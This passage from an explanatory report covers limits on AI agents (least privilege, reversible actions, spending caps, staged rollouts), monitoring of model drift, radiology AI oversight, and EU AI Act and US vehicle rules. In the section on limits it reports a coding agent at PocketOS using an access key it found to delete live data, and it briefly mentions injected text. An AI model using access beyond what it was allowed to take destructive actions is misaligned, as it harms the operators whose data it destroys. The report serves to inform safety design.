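Stopping can also cause damage in software. If an agent halts while moving records between two databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. Programmers prevent this with transactions, which either complete every step or undo them all. When a hospital switches off a faulty sepsis alarm, doctors have to rely on their own judgement, which works only if they can still recognise sepsis without the alarm.

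### Limits on what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. If the access key that the coding agent found at PocketOS had lacked permission to delete live data, the agent's command would have failed. Ordinary software enforces such limits regardless of what the model outputs. CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two use similar restrictions to limit what injected text can do.

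When a task needs dangerous permissions, the operator can make the actions reversible. Software can keep deleted files for 30 days, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and store backups where the agent's keys don't work. Separate backups would have survived the deletion at PocketOS. Holding an email helps only if someone checks it before the ten minutes are up.

Spending and rate limits cap the losses that build up before anyone notices a failure. An agent that can make ten payments an hour, each of up to $50, could lose $12,000 in a day. A daily spending limit of $500 would reduce that to $500. But if a company runs 500 such agents and one attack works on all of them, it could still lose $250,000 in a day, so it also needs a limit on total spending across all agents.

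In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a few users or vehicles first. Suppose a software update makes each car fail once in 1,000 days on average, and the company has 3,000 cars. Updating them all at once would cause about 21 failures in the first week. Updating only 30 would cause about 0.2, but the company would have only a 19% chance of seeing the fault that week. A second stage of 300 cars for two weeks would cause about four failures and have about a 98% chance of revealing the fault.

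Neither stage would likely reveal a fault that appears only in a blackout. Staging also delays corrections. While Waymo was rolling out its school bus correction, cars that had not yet received it could still pass stopped buses.

### Noticing that a model has got worse

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or in how they relate to the right answers. To measure its effect on accuracy directly, an operator needs the right answers, but a bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays. Without those answers, a monitor can detect only changes in the inputs, according to research cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). If a recession makes borrowers with the same records more likely to default, their applications may look the same as before.

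*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives an example from a simulated mental-health classifier. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without the correct labels gave a reliable signal. One of them compared 22 input features with their original distributions and raised occasional alarms even before the drift began. False alarms are hard to avoid with that many comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 20% of checks across all 22 features would produce at least one.

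The simulation also tested a monitor that used the correct answers. When the answers arrived immediately, the monitor raised an alarm shortly after precision began to fall. When they arrived a week late, the alarm was late by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

Another method estimates the model's accuracy from its confidence, assuming that the model is calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates are typically too high after a concept shift, because the model's confidence still reflects the old relationship between inputs and answers.

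*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three drift detectors on chest X-rays, with drift caused by the arrival of COVID-19 and by artificial changes. The results depended heavily on the number of images and on the patients' characteristics. A model's measured performance did not reliably show whether its inputs had drifted. A drift alarm therefore gives an operator reason to investigate but does not prove that the model is failing.

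Many other tests use artificial data, and according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), it is unclear whether their conclusions apply to real settings. In medicine, only a few recent reports describe monitoring in actual operation, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

Hospitals can also compare an AI system's output with the radiologist's final report, as five radiology societies suggest in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. But the radiologist may have seen the AI's output first. If radiologists start to accept more of its errors, agreement rises and the system appears to improve.

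When no radiologist reads the images, even this comparison is impossible. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared. Small samples reveal changes slowly. Suppose the AI clears 1,000 X-rays a day, radiologists check 20 of them, and the share with a missed abnormality doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Over 100 days, the radiologists would find about 20 misses instead of 10. By then, the AI would have missed about 500 more abnormal X-rays than at the old rate.

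Under Chow's rule, reviewers see only the cases the model is unsure about. An operator that uses the rule also needs to have reviewers check a random sample of the other cases, because otherwise they would never see the model's confident mistakes.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and robustness for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin will generally have to comply only if its design later changes significantly,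 but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Awareness alone may also achieve little. In the *Safety Nudges* study, warnings made users more aware of possible harms but hardly more likely to question flagged answers.

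The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and suggests backup and fail-safe plans. It also requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", but sets no minimum robust accuracy. *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, report serious incidents, keep logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems. If an organisation has reason to think a system presents a risk as defined in the EU AI Act, it must suspend the system's use. A coding agent that maintains a rental company's database would usually fall outside both of the Act's annexes on high-risk systems, so none of these duties would apply to it.

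Cars come mainly under separate vehicle laws. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect, including one in software, must report it to NHTSA and fix it for free, and the agency can order a recall if the manufacturer doesn't act. A recall doesn't have to take cars off the road. Waymo filed the school bus recall after correcting its cars, and the flood recall before it had a permanent fix. NHTSA can also investigate whether a correction was adequate, as it is doing in the school bus case.
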